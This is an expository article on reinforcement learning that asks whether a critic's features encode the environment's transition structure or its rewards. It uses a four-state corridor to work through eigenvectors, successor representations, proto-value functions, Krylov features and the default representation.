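# Do critics in reinforcement learning encode the environment's structure or its rewards?

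## Critics, their features and the two kinds of content

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many agents contain a critic, a neural network or part of one that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onward. The critic first converts the situation into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to make its prediction. These features could describe the environment's structure, meaning which situations lead to which, and so be equally useful under a different reward. They could also contain little beyond what is relevant to one particular reward. Researchers studying what a trained agent has learned need some idea of which to expect, and this depends on the training method and how often reward arrives.

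### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state, and the agent chooses an action using its policy, which assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the return finite when a task never ends and gives near rewards more weight, which generally pushes an agent to reach its goals sooner.

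The value function, V, gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows its current policy. The agent cannot observe V directly because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it sees immediate rewards, whereas a state's value depends on the future. A network called the critic therefore estimates V, while another, the actor, holds the policy. During training, the algorithm compares the outcome of an action with the critic's prediction and makes the action more likely if the outcome was better. The actor and critic can share most of their layers or have separate ones, and Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compare these designs in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In a shared network, the features also have to serve the actor, so we cannot attribute everything in them to value prediction.

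A critic's last step is simple arithmetic. Its final hidden layer produces K features for a state, and the head, a list of K weights w, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Stacking the features of all states into a table Φ, with one row per state, gives

V = Φw.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, use this formula to model a deep reinforcement-learning agent and, following common usage, call Φ the agent's representation. In older work, the designer often chose Φ in advance and the agent learned only w. A deep network learns both at once from the same errors, so what ends up in Φ is an open question.

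### A corridor of four states

A very small environment illustrates these ideas. It has four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. At each step the agent moves left or right with equal probability, and it stays where it is if the move would take it past an end. The discount factor is 0.9.

The transition matrix P lists the probability of going from each state to each other state in one step under the current policy. For the corridor its rows are (½, ½, 0, 0), (½, 0, ½, 0), (0, ½, 0, ½) and (0, 0, ½, ½). If the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in state 4 and nothing elsewhere, the values of the four states, from left to right, are 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97. They rise towards the rewarded end because an agent that starts closer gets there sooner and more often.

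An agent that does not know P has two basic ways to learn these numbers. In Monte Carlo learning, it moves through the environment for a long time, adds up the discounted rewards it received after leaving a state, and moves its estimate for that state towards the total. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, it looks one step ahead. Suppose the agent steps from state 3 to state 4, receives no reward, and currently estimates the value of state 4 as 2. The TD target for state 3 is then 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the estimate for state 3 moves towards that. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the Monte Carlo target requires a whole episode, while the TD target is available at every step. However, a TD target contains another estimate, which may be wrong. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. It spreads TD estimates from state to state along the transitions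 in P, which may leave traces of P in what the critic learns.

An observer can also use P to find which states belong close together. If we assign a number to each state, P replaces it with the average of the numbers the agent could see one step later. Most patterns of numbers change shape under this operation, but a few are only multiplied by a constant, which can shrink them, reduce them to zero or flip their sign. These patterns are the eigenvectors of P, and the constants are their eigenvalues. The corridor has four eigenvectors.

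| Pattern | Eigenvalue | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Left against right | 0.707 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.54 |
| Ends against middle | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fast alternation | −0.707 | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 1.31 |

The constant pattern never changes, since the average of equal numbers is that number. The left-against-right pattern fades slowly, keeping 71% of its size after one step and about 3% after ten, because an agent on the left tends to stay on the left for a while. The ends-against-middle pattern disappears after one step, since an agent that starts at an end is then equally likely to be at that end or in the middle. The alternating pattern flips sign at every step as it shrinks. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) describes such eigenvectors as the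 different time-scales on which a random walk spreads over the states.

The last column shows how sharply a pattern jumps between connected states, using a measure from *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026). The measure takes the squared difference between the pattern's values at every pair of states, weights it by the probability of moving from one to the other, adds these up, halves the sum and takes the square root. A pattern with a large eigenvalue is smooth by this measure. The smoothest patterns therefore work as coordinates. In the corridor, the second eigenvector alone puts the four states in the right order, from 0.65 down to −0.65. The resulting diffusion-like map places states by how easily the agent moves between them, which need not match how similar they look. In a house with thin walls, two spots on either side of a wall would be close on a floor plan but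 far apart on this map.

### The replacement test

Nothing in that table depends on where the reward is. If the reward moves from state 4 to state 1, the eigenvectors don't change, but the values reverse to 3.97, 2.63, 1.87 and 1.53. This difference lets us define the two kinds of content. Environment topology is the information contained in P alone, namely which states lead to which and how quickly. Reward content is whatever in a representation would change if we replaced the reward function and kept P fixed. We can classify a feature by making that replacement, in practice or on paper, and checking whether the feature changes.

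Researchers who use such eigenvectors as ready-made features call them proto-value functions. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes them as task independent because they use no information about reward. *Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* (2015) bases them on "the topology of the state space" but adds that the reward structure also affects which states should count as neighbours.

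A feature can pass the replacement test without encoding how the states connect. For example, the corridor's critic could have four features, each equal to 1 in one state and 0 in the other three. These features identify the state, but they stay the same if the reward changes or if someone adds a door from state 1 to state 4. Showing that a feature encodes topology therefore also requires the opposite replacement, which alters P and keeps the reward fixed.

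Psychologists have tested both replacements on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which participants learned two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the third stimuli between the two sequences, depending on the condition. Swapping the third stimuli changed where each second stimulus led. During this phase participants saw only the later part of each sequence. They then chose between the two opening stimuli, which they had not seen since the swap, and their choice showed how well they had carried the change back to the start of each sequence.

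P depends on the policy as well as the environment. An agent that earns reward in state 4 will normally learn to walk right, so its transition matrix will differ from the random walker's. If the reward moves to state 1 and training continues, the agent learns to walk left and P changes again. Reward can thus alter a map indirectly, by changing where the agent goes. The replacement test deliberately excludes this indirect effect by holding the policy fixed, which isolates what the reward contributes directly to the critic. When two agents are trained from scratch on different rewards, both effects are present, so a difference between their features need not be reward content in the test's sense.

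### What an interpreter could learn

Someone who studies a trained agent from the inside usually wants to know what it can distinguish and what its training pushed it towards. Topology bears on the first. If a critic's features place the corridor's states in order, that is evidence that the agent, or at least the critic, separates left from right and near from far. This helps in judging what the agent might manage on another task, but it does not show which end of the corridor was rewarded. Critics for two random walkers rewarded at opposite ends could have identical map-like features and differ only in the weights of the head.

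Reward content might show what the agent was trained to pursue. If a critic's features depend on the reward, an observer who does not know the reward function, or who suspects that it rewarded something its designers did not intend, might find signs of it in those features. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, argue for roughly this kind of audit. They want to find the features of a situation that have an outsized effect on the predicted return before those features lead the agent into bad behaviour. However, the critic predicts reward while the actor chooses the actions, so how far one can infer the agent's goals from the critic is a separate problem.

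### Three places to look

A claim that a critic "encodes" something can be about its scalar output, the span of its last-layer features, or information that a second program could decode from its earlier layers. Whether the same network encodes the environment's structure or its rewards can depend on which of these is meant.

A critic outputs a single number per state, and an observer can learn a good deal by changing the state and seeing how the number changes. The experiment by Naderi and colleagues is one example of this approach, and it shows both what the approach can reveal and what it cannot.

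Naderi and colleagues trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. The agent can collect a diamond only if it carries an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states in which the agent faced a diamond with the pickaxe in hand and made edited copies without the pickaxe, without the diamond, or without either. The critic gave the original state the highest value in 95.6% of cases.

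The pickaxe rule is a fact about the environment's dynamics, but it appears in the critic's output because diamonds lead to reward. If they led to none, immediately or later, the rule would make no difference to V, and an accurate critic's output would not show it. A rule can also be missing from the output when there is a reward. Stone requires a wood pickaxe, but this critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's use of the inventory as a sign of progress, since an agent with more tools has already collected more of the available reward. The agent still mines stone in practically every episode, so its behaviour fits the rule even though the critic's output does not reveal it.

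The span of the features is the set of all functions of the state that one could produce by changing the head w and leaving Φ alone. Lyle and Rowland note that a critic can express V exactly only if the span contains V. This is a weak requirement, since V is one direction in a space with as many dimensions as there are states, and the rest of the span is unconstrained. In the corridor, for example, one critic has the four separate indicator features described above, and its weights are the four values. Another has a single feature, equal to 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97 in the four states, and a weight of 1. The two critics give the same output in every state. When the reward moves to state 1, changing the weights is enough to correct the first critic but not the second, because the new values, 3.97, 2.63, 1.87 and 1.53, are not a multiple of the second critic's feature.

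Earlier layers may hold information that the last layer has dropped or rearranged. To find it, researchers train a small program called a probe to recover some fact about the state from a layer's activity, or they estimate mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Garcin and colleagues estimate, among other things, the mutual information between the features and the value of a state, and how easily one can tell the features of two consecutive observations from those of two unrelated ones. The measure based on consecutive observations comes close to topology, but the one based on value does not isolate reward content, because value depends on P as well as on reward.

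A probe can decode a fact from a layer merely because the input contained it. If the corridor's critic receives the state's number as input, a probe will find the agent's position in an early layer even before training, so probe results should at least be compared with those from an untrained network. Decodable information can also be lost before the output. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at both ends of the corridor, the values become 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 5.5. A critic with one feature equal to these values treats states 1 and 4 as the same, and no probe on that feature could separate them. The layer before it may still distinguish left from right, or it may have merged them too, and the output is the same either way.

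## How a value function combines reward with the environment's dynamics

Training pushes a critic's output towards V, the value function of the current policy. In a small environment, we can calculate exactly how much structure V contains before asking how a network learns it. The reward determines which patterns can appear in V, and the dynamics determine what those patterns look like and how much weight each one gets. This division is clear only while the policy stays fixed.

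### From rewards to expected visits

V satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states that may come next. In the corridor with a reward in state 4, state 2 earns nothing itself and its neighbours are worth 1.53 and 2.63, so its value is 0.9 × (½ × 1.53 + ½ × 2.63) = 1.87. With r as the list of rewards, one such equation per state gives

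V = r + γPV.

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. Since γ is below 1, this matrix has an inverse, and

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

*An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs* (Petrik, 2007) expands the inverse into the series r + γPr + γ²P²r + ⋯. The term Pᵗr gives the expected reward t steps from now for each starting state, and the series adds up these terms, discounting each by γᵗ.

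The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ contains no reward. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state i, where a visit t steps away counts as γᵗ. Researchers call it the successor representation. For the random walker in the corridor it looks like this:

| Start | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 | Visits to state 3 | Visits to state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
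| State 1 | 3.97 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| State 2 | 2.63 | 3.21 | 2.29 | 1.87 |
| State 3 | 1.87 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| State 4 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.63 | 3.97 |

Each row adds up to 10, the discounted number of all future steps. To get V, we multiply each column by the reward in its state and add the columns. With a reward of 1 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere, V is the last column. *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Bellemare, 2020) uses the same formula for action values, which predict the return after taking a given action in a given state. Each row and column then stands for a state-action pair.

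The formula keeps dynamics and reward in separate factors, but a critic outputs only their product. An observer who knew P and γ could undo the multiplication and recover r. Without P and γ, a high value could mean either that a state is itself rewarding or that it leads to one that is.

### Splitting the reward into patterns

The eigenvectors of P show what this multiplication does to a reward. Suppose P is symmetric, meaning the agent is as likely to step from state i to state j as from j to i. P then has a full set of eigenvectors u_k, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, like the four patterns of the corridor. Any reward r is a weighted sum of these patterns. The weight on u_k is the dot product r·u_k, which we get by multiplying r and u_k entry by entry and adding the results.

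Each application of P multiplies u_k by its eigenvalue λ_k. In the series for V, pattern k therefore appears 1 + γλ_k + γ²λ_k² + … times over, which adds up to 1/(1 − γλ_k). Summing over the patterns gives

V = Σ (r·u_k) / (1 − γλ_k) u_k.

The coefficient r·u_k comes from the reward. The patterns come from the dynamics, and the amplification factors 1/(1 − γλ_k) depend on both the dynamics and γ. A pattern with an eigenvalue near 1 persists for many steps, so its contributions accumulate. If the eigenvalue is negative, the pattern changes sign at every step and its contributions partly cancel.

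The table below shows the results for the corridor with a reward of 1 at the right end. The last two columns exclude the constant pattern and give each remaining pattern's share of the sum of squared coefficients.

| Pattern | Amplification | Coefficient in reward | Coefficient in value | Share of reward | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | – | – |
| Left against right | 2.75 | −0.65 | −1.80 | 57% | 92% |
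| Ends against middle | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 7% |
| Fast alternation | 0.61 | −0.27 | −0.17 | 10% | 1% |

The reward is nonzero in only one state, so it is a combination of all four patterns. Amplification then strengthens the left-against-right pattern and weakens the alternating one, which produces values that rise along the corridor, V = (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97). V orders the states the same way as the slowest non-constant eigenvector, so a critic that learned V would appear to encode the corridor's layout, although reward was its only training signal.

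Value functions in larger tasks can show the same bias towards smooth patterns. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) examined a near-optimal policy for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Smooth eigenvectors dominate the policy's value function, but reproducing the function's sharp edge also requires some eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues.

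### A reward that cancels the slowest pattern

Amplification has no effect on a pattern that is absent from the reward. If there is a reward of 1 at each end of the corridor, the left-against-right pattern has a dot product of zero with the reward, because the pattern is 0.65 in state 1 and −0.65 in state 4. The alternation is also absent for the same reason. The constant pattern, amplified by 10, and the ends-against-middle pattern, amplified by 1, add up to V = (5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5). This value function contains none of the left-against-right pattern, which is the slowest non-constant pattern and the one that best describes the corridor's layout.

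Petrik concludes that to approximate V with a few eigenvectors, one should choose those with the largest product of coefficient and amplification, which are not necessarily those with the largest eigenvalues. He tested this with a random walker in two 10-by-10 rooms joined by a one-cell doorway. One of his rewards was perpendicular to the top 190 eigenvectors, so the value function contained none of them. This reward was the easiest of his three to approximate for every method he tried except the one that took eigenvectors in order of smoothness.

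*Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error left after fitting a value function with only the k smoothest eigenvectors. It uses the average-reward setting, which drops discounting and measures each reward against its long-run average. For any reward, the squared error is at most that reward's squared size, after subtracting its average, divided by the product of two eigenvalues of I − P (or of a symmetrised version if P is not symmetric). One is the smallest eigenvalue above zero, which is low when a bottleneck divides the environment. The other belongs to the smoothest eigenvector left out.

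For the corridor with two eigenvectors kept and a reward at the right end, the bound on the squared error is 0.64 and the actual error is 0.07, about 5% of the value function's squared size. With rewards at both ends, the bound is 0.85 and the actual error is 0.25, which is all of the value function's variation between states. Good connectivity limits how much the smooth eigenvectors can miss, but it does not guarantee that they capture any of this variation.

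### What the discount factor does

The discount factor controls how far V moves away from the reward. At γ = 0 every amplification factor equals 1 and V is the reward itself, with no trace of the dynamics. As γ rises, the slow patterns gain on the fast ones. For the corridor with a reward at the right end:

| γ | Constant | Left against right | Ends against middle | Fast alternation | Left–right share of non-constant value |
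|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.55 | 1 | 0.74 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.75 | 1 | 0.61 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.33 | 1 | 0.59 | 95% |

The left–right share barely changes after γ = 0.9 because, with only four states, the walker's position depends little on where it started after a few steps. In a corridor of 30 states built the same way, the slowest non-constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.995. Its amplification rises from 9.5 at γ = 0.9 to 65 at γ = 0.99, while that of the fifth non-constant pattern rises only from 4.5 to 7, so the ratio between them grows from about two to about nine. A critic with a short horizon mostly reflects what lies near the rewards, and a longer horizon gives more weight to the large-scale layout.

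The constant pattern grows fastest, and it contains no information about the states. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits V into a constant equal to the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, a differential value that does not depend on γ, and an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The random walker in the corridor earns ¼ per step on average, so the constant is 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99, while the gap between the best and worst states grows only from 2.4 to 2.9. In the paper's three-state example, the values rise from between 3.9 and 6.2 at γ = 0.8 to about 100 at γ = 0.99. With the constant subtracted, they stay between about −1.1 and 1.2 at every setting of γ.

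Naik and colleagues treat γ as a parameter of the learning algorithm, separate from the task. Two critics trained in the same environment with the same reward and policy can therefore have value functions that contain different proportions of structure and reward, only because their discount factors differ. Anyone comparing critics should also subtract the constant first, since at a high γ it accounts for nearly all of V's size.

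### When the policy follows the reward

So far the agent in the corridor has walked at random. If it instead always steps right, as it would learn to do with a reward at that end, state 4 has a value of 10, because it gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Each step away from state 4 multiplies the value by 0.9, so V = (7.29, 8.1, 9, 10). These values are a discounted distance to the goal, and an observer could use them to work out how many steps each state is from the end.

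The map depends on whether the policy leads to the reward. If the reward moves to state 1 and the agent continues to walk right, V becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). An agent that starts in state 1 collects one reward and never returns, and the other three states all have the same value. If the agent then learns to walk left with further training, V becomes (10, 9, 8.1, 7.29), which is again a distance map but centred on the other end.

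The eigenvector formula fails for the always-right policy. Here P replaces each state's number with that of the state to its right, and state 4 keeps its own. P's only eigenvectors are patterns that are the same in every state and patterns that are zero everywhere except state 1. These give only two independent eigenvectors, and four states need four, so V is not a sum of eigenvectors. The formula V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r still holds.

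Assuming a symmetric P is a real limitation, because trained agents usually have a preferred direction. Giorgi and colleagues point out that the assumption excludes most cases of practical interest. They give deterministic environments with a uniformly random policy as an example that satisfies it, but Lyle and Rowland note that a random walk on a chain need not have a symmetric P. The corridor's P is symmetric because the agent stays put when it hits an end. If it bounced back instead, it would go from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1 and return with probability ½. That P would still have a full set of real eigenvectors, so a version of the formula would still hold, but the coefficients would no longer be plain dot products.

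Several methods handle less convenient cases. Petrik mentions the Jordan decomposition, which generalises eigenvectors and works for any P, but he considers it slow and numerically unstable. Giorgi and colleagues use a symmetrised walk that follows the policy's transitions forwards or backwards in time with equal probability. Their analysis requires an agent that keeps returning to every state, which the always-right agent does not do. Ghosh and Bellemare show that features from the Schur decomposition, which also exists for every P, make TD learning stable, though they are hard to estimate from samples.

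Adding a little randomness to the policy can also restore the eigenvectors. Lyle and Rowland made their agent take a random action 1% of the time in a 30-state chain so that its P would meet the assumptions of their analysis. If the always-right agent in the corridor does the same, P has four eigenvalues, 1, 0.10, 0 and −0.10, and V hardly changes. The largest eigenvalue below 1 is 0.10, compared with 0.71 for the random walker, because the agent soon ends up on the right wherever it starts. Judging by its eigenvalues, the corridor has no slow structure, although its walls are unchanged.

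The successor representation changes as well. For the always-right agent, the row for state 1 is (1, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29), so 73% of its discounted visits are to state 4. The last column of the matrix is (7.29, 8.1, 9, 10), which is V. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) describes the successor representation as reward-agnostic. Its formula contains no reward, but it does depend on a policy, as the definition in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes explicit. The graphs from which researchers compute map-like features also depend on a policy. In *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026), the weights of the connections between states come from the policy's transition matrix.

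Reward can also split the environment into two halves that a trained agent never moves between. With rewards at both ends, the agent goes to the nearer one, so states 1 and 2 lead left and states 3 and 4 lead right. The difference between the left and right halves no longer fades, and its eigenvalue in P rises from 0.71 to 1. However, V is (10, 9, 9, 10), which still does not distinguish the halves.

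Topology under a trained policy therefore reflects the reward, although the replacement test does not detect this because it holds the policy fixed. An interpreter who finds that a critic's map leads every state towards one place has learned something about the reward, even if every feature in the map is topological by definition. The map also omits transitions that are possible in the environment but that the agent never makes. For example, an agent that can move left in the corridor but never does has no leftward transitions in its P.

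One way to keep reward out of the map is to compute the map for a fixed policy rather than the agent's own. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) computes eigenvectors for a fixed reference policy, such as a random walk, and has the agent choose the actions with the highest values under that policy. When the goal moves, the agent has to relearn only the coefficients of the reward. In a walled grid with 84 free cells, where the goal switched between two places every 250,000 steps, these agents kept a near-maximal return through every switch, whereas DQN, a standard deep network that learns action values directly, lost most of its return each time.

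The drawback is that the values describe the reference policy rather than the agent's own. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues show that an agent acting on these values still reaches a single goal, at least when the values are exact and moves are deterministic, but can get trapped when some rewards are positive and others negative. Ordinary critics instead estimate the value of a policy that changes as the agent learns.

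### One direction in feature space

All of this describes V, which constrains only one of the directions that a critic's features span. The left-against-right pattern makes up 92% of V's variation in the corridor, but the critic may have no feature that resembles it, because the network can build V from different parts than the ones used in this analysis.

For the reward at the right end, a critic whose features are the constant and the left-against-right eigenvectors has a best fit of (1.33, 2.01, 2.99, 3.67), which is close to the true values. A critic with a single feature proportional to V fits them exactly, so it scores better on a training objective that measures only the accuracy of V, though its feature changes whenever the reward does. Adding the four eigenvectors, or four random features, to this second critic with weights of zero would not change its score.

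Learning adds a constraint because a critic trained by bootstrapping has to express a sequence of value functions on the way to the final one, as Lyle and Rowland point out. In the corridor, when an agent starts as a random walker and ends by always stepping right, its value function goes from (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97) to (7.29, 8.1, 9, 10). Neither list is a multiple of the other, so a critic with one feature would have to change that feature, while a critic with two suitable features could represent both lists by changing only its weights. This constraint still leaves most of a large network's features undetermined. Those features depend on how the network was initialized, which update rule trained it and what else it had to predict.

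## Feature sets that ignore reward, follow it or mix the two

Fitting V leaves most of a critic's features undetermined, so researchers who construct features by formula must choose what else to put into them. Some compute features from P alone, some start from the reward, and others combine reward and transitions in a single matrix. Each construction has an exact definition, so we can compare a trained critic's features with it.

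### Proto-value functions and the successor representation

Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, let an agent explore, for example by walking at random, and build a graph from its transitions. Each node is a state, and links join states that the agent moves between. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W, where W is the matrix of link weights and D is a diagonal matrix containing each state's total weight. The proto-value functions are the smoothest eigenvectors of L over the graph, those with the smallest eigenvalues. In the corridor, with a weight of 1 for each pair of neighbours, L = 2(I − P), so the first two proto-value functions are the constant and left-against-right eigenvectors of P.

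The graph's links have no direction, so proto-value functions can exist even where P lacks a full set of eigenvectors. In the corridor, the always-right agent produces the same graph as the random walker, and so the same features. Mahadevan and Maggioni add that the graph can be much easier to estimate than a policy's true transition matrix. Petrik objects that the graph is poorly motivated and makes the method hard to analyse, so he uses the eigenvectors of P instead. The two approaches agree when the walk is random and its transitions are symmetric, as they are for the random walker in the corridor.

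The successor representation leads to the same features. Its four columns in the corridor span every function of the state, so a designer who wants fewer features has to compress it, usually by keeping its top eigenvectors or the closely related singular vectors. When P is symmetric, the eigenvalues of the successor representation are the amplification factors, so its top eigenvectors are the slowest patterns.

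*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) explains what this compression optimises. Suppose we put a reward of 1 in each state in turn and compute the random policy's value function for each placement. Apart from how the constant feature is treated, the d features that fit all of these value functions with the smallest total squared error span the same space as the first d proto-value functions. In the corridor, two proto-value functions leave a total squared error of 1.37 over the four placements, and no other pair of features does better. Proto-value functions therefore suit an agent that has no information about where the reward will be.

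Mahadevan and Maggioni defend ignoring the reward on similar grounds. An agent can reuse the features for several tasks in the same environment, because bottlenecks and symmetries stay the same when the reward changes. An agent that is still learning also does not know the true reward function, so features based on an estimate would inherit its errors. They concede that an agent with an accurate model would benefit from using the reward.

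### Krylov and Bellman-error features

Krylov features start from the reward and apply P repeatedly, giving r, Pr, P²r and so on, which are the terms of the series for V without their discounts. The series is infinite, but Petrik explains that finitely many of these features can represent V exactly, because the later ones are linear combinations of the earlier ones. If P has a full set of eigenvectors, the number needed is the number of distinct eigenvalues among the eigenvectors that make up the reward.

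With a reward of 1 at each end of the corridor, r = (1, 0, 0, 1) combines only the constant and ends-against-middle patterns, so two features, r and Pr, are enough. Pr = (½, ½, ½, ½) because every state has a one-in-two chance of leading to an end. V is r + 9Pr = (5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5), where 9 is the sum of 0.9, 0.81 and all later powers of γ.

Another way to generate features is to use the errors of the current value estimate. A Bellman-error method fits an estimate V̂ with the features it has, computes the Bellman error r + γPV̂ − V̂ (the average TD target minus the estimate) for every state, and adds the result as a new feature. In the corridor, if r is the only feature, TD learning settles on a weight of 1.82. The estimate is then 1.82 at the ends and 0 in the middle, and the Bellman error is (0, 0.82, 0.82, 0). Adding this error as a second feature makes an exact fit possible.

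The two features from this procedure, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.82, 0.82, 0), span the same space as the Krylov pair. *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) proves that this always happens when both methods start from r. The Bellman-error features have the advantage of being perpendicular to each other. An earlier paper, *Analyzing Feature Generation for Value-Function Approximation* (Parr, Painter-Wakefield and colleagues), proves that each added feature also tightens a bound on the approximation error.

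### Exactness for one reward and reuse across many

The table below compares pairs of features in the corridor. Each entry is the squared error of the best fit to V, summed over the four states. The last column adds up the errors for a reward of 1 placed in each state in turn.

| Pair of features | Reward at both ends | Reward at right end | Total over four placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and left against right (proto-value functions) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.37 |
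| r and Pr for the reward at both ends | 0 | 3.26 | 7.94 |
| r and Pr for the reward at the right end | 50.5 | 5.85 | 54.5 |
| Constant and the reward at the right end | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4.26 |

When both ends have reward, the Krylov pair represents V exactly, while the proto-value functions give only a constant value of 5. If only the right end has reward, the original Krylov pair misses nearly all the variation in V because it gives states 1 and 4 the same value. The same proto-value functions now approximate V well.

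The third row shows that features tailored to a reward are not always good for that reward. A reward at the right end has a component along all four eigenvectors, so an exact fit needs four Krylov features. The first two, (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, ½, ½), are zero in states 1 and 2, where V is 1.53 and 1.87. Each additional Krylov feature reaches one state further from the reward, so two features cover only half the corridor.

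Parr and colleagues explain where such errors come from. They prove that once a critic with fixed features has finished TD learning, its values equal those of an approximate model built from the features. This model uses the features to predict the immediate reward and the features' own expected values at the next step, with both predictions fitted by least squares. The critic's Bellman error is therefore the sum of a reward error and a feature error, with the feature error discounted and weighted by the head.

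Eigenvectors of P predict their own next values perfectly, so they have no feature error and all of the Bellman error comes from the reward. The critic then has the correct values for the closest reward that the features can express, rather than for the true reward. With the two proto-value functions and a reward at both ends, the closest reward is ½ in every state, which gives a value of 5 everywhere. The old Krylov pair fails in the same way when the reward moves to the right end. Its closest reward is ½ at each end, which gives values of (2.75, 2.25, 2.25, 2.75).

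Krylov features normally have the opposite problem. They include r, so their reward error is zero, and any remaining error comes from failing to predict the next features. A critic can have both errors and still be exact. If its only feature is V, that feature usually predicts neither the reward nor its own next value correctly, but the two errors cancel.

Parr and colleagues tested this account on a 50-state chain, a two-room grid and a version of blackjack. In blackjack, proto-value functions added in order of smoothness had almost no feature error, but they could not represent the reward until the last few were added, so the overall fit was very poor. Bellman-error features reduced the error fairly quickly. A small set of proto-value functions also represented the reward poorly on the chain. These tests evaluated a fixed policy for one known reward, which favours reward-driven features.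 Parr and colleagues describe these features' dependence on a particular policy and reward as both a strength and a weakness.

Which features fit V better also depends on the discount factor and the number of features. In Petrik's two-room grid, with a smooth reward and γ = 0.99, eigenvectors fit better than Krylov features up to 10 features, and Krylov features fit much better beyond that. A lower γ generally favours Krylov features because V is then closer to r. Petrik suggests that Krylov features capture short-term behaviour and eigenvectors long-term behaviour, and he proposes an augmented set of a few top eigenvectors followed by Krylov features. In the corridor with a reward at the right end, a mixed set of the constant, the left-against-right pattern and r leaves a squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.027 for the three smoothest eigenvectors and 2.35 for three Krylov features.

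Reuse also matters within a single task, because the agent's policy changes as it learns. Bellemare and colleagues trained a network with 16 features to predict the value function of a random policy in a grid of four rooms. The features looked like the value function or its negative, and captured little beyond the rough distance to the goal. An agent that tried to learn a good policy with these features did badly, and adding more features of the same kind did not help. Proto-value functions worked much better in the same test, even though the network's features were learned from the task's own reward.

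### The default representation

A Krylov set changes entirely with the reward, while proto-value functions don't depend on it. The default representation combines the two by modifying the successor representation's map of the environment according to the reward. Piray and Daw introduced it in a 2021 neuroscience study, and Tse and colleagues developed its theory for reinforcement learning.

The setting is a modified decision problem with a default policy, such as a random walk. At each step, the agent pays a penalty that depends on how far its transition probabilities depart from those of the default policy. There is no discounting, and every state in which the task continues has a negative reward. If P is the transition matrix of the default policy and κ is the weight of the penalty, the default representation is

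Z = [diag(exp(−r/κ)) − P]⁻¹,

where diag(exp(−r/κ)) is a matrix with the numbers exp(−r/κ) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The entry of Z for states i and j is a sum over every path from i to j, where each path contributes its probability multiplied by exp(total reward along the path/κ). The successor representation uses the same sum but multiplies each path's probability by γ raised to the number of steps instead. It therefore gives less weight to long paths, while the default representation gives less weight to paths with low total reward.

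If every state has the same negative reward, a path's total reward depends only on its length, so the two sums should agree up to scale. Tse and colleagues prove that in this case, if both matrices use the same policy, they have the same eigenvectors, and if the matrices are also symmetric, the eigenvectors come in the same order. This is because diag(exp(−r/κ)) is a number c times the identity matrix, so Z is [cI − P]⁻¹. Its eigenvectors are those of P, with eigenvalues 1/(c − λ_k), which rise with λ_k, as the amplification factors do.

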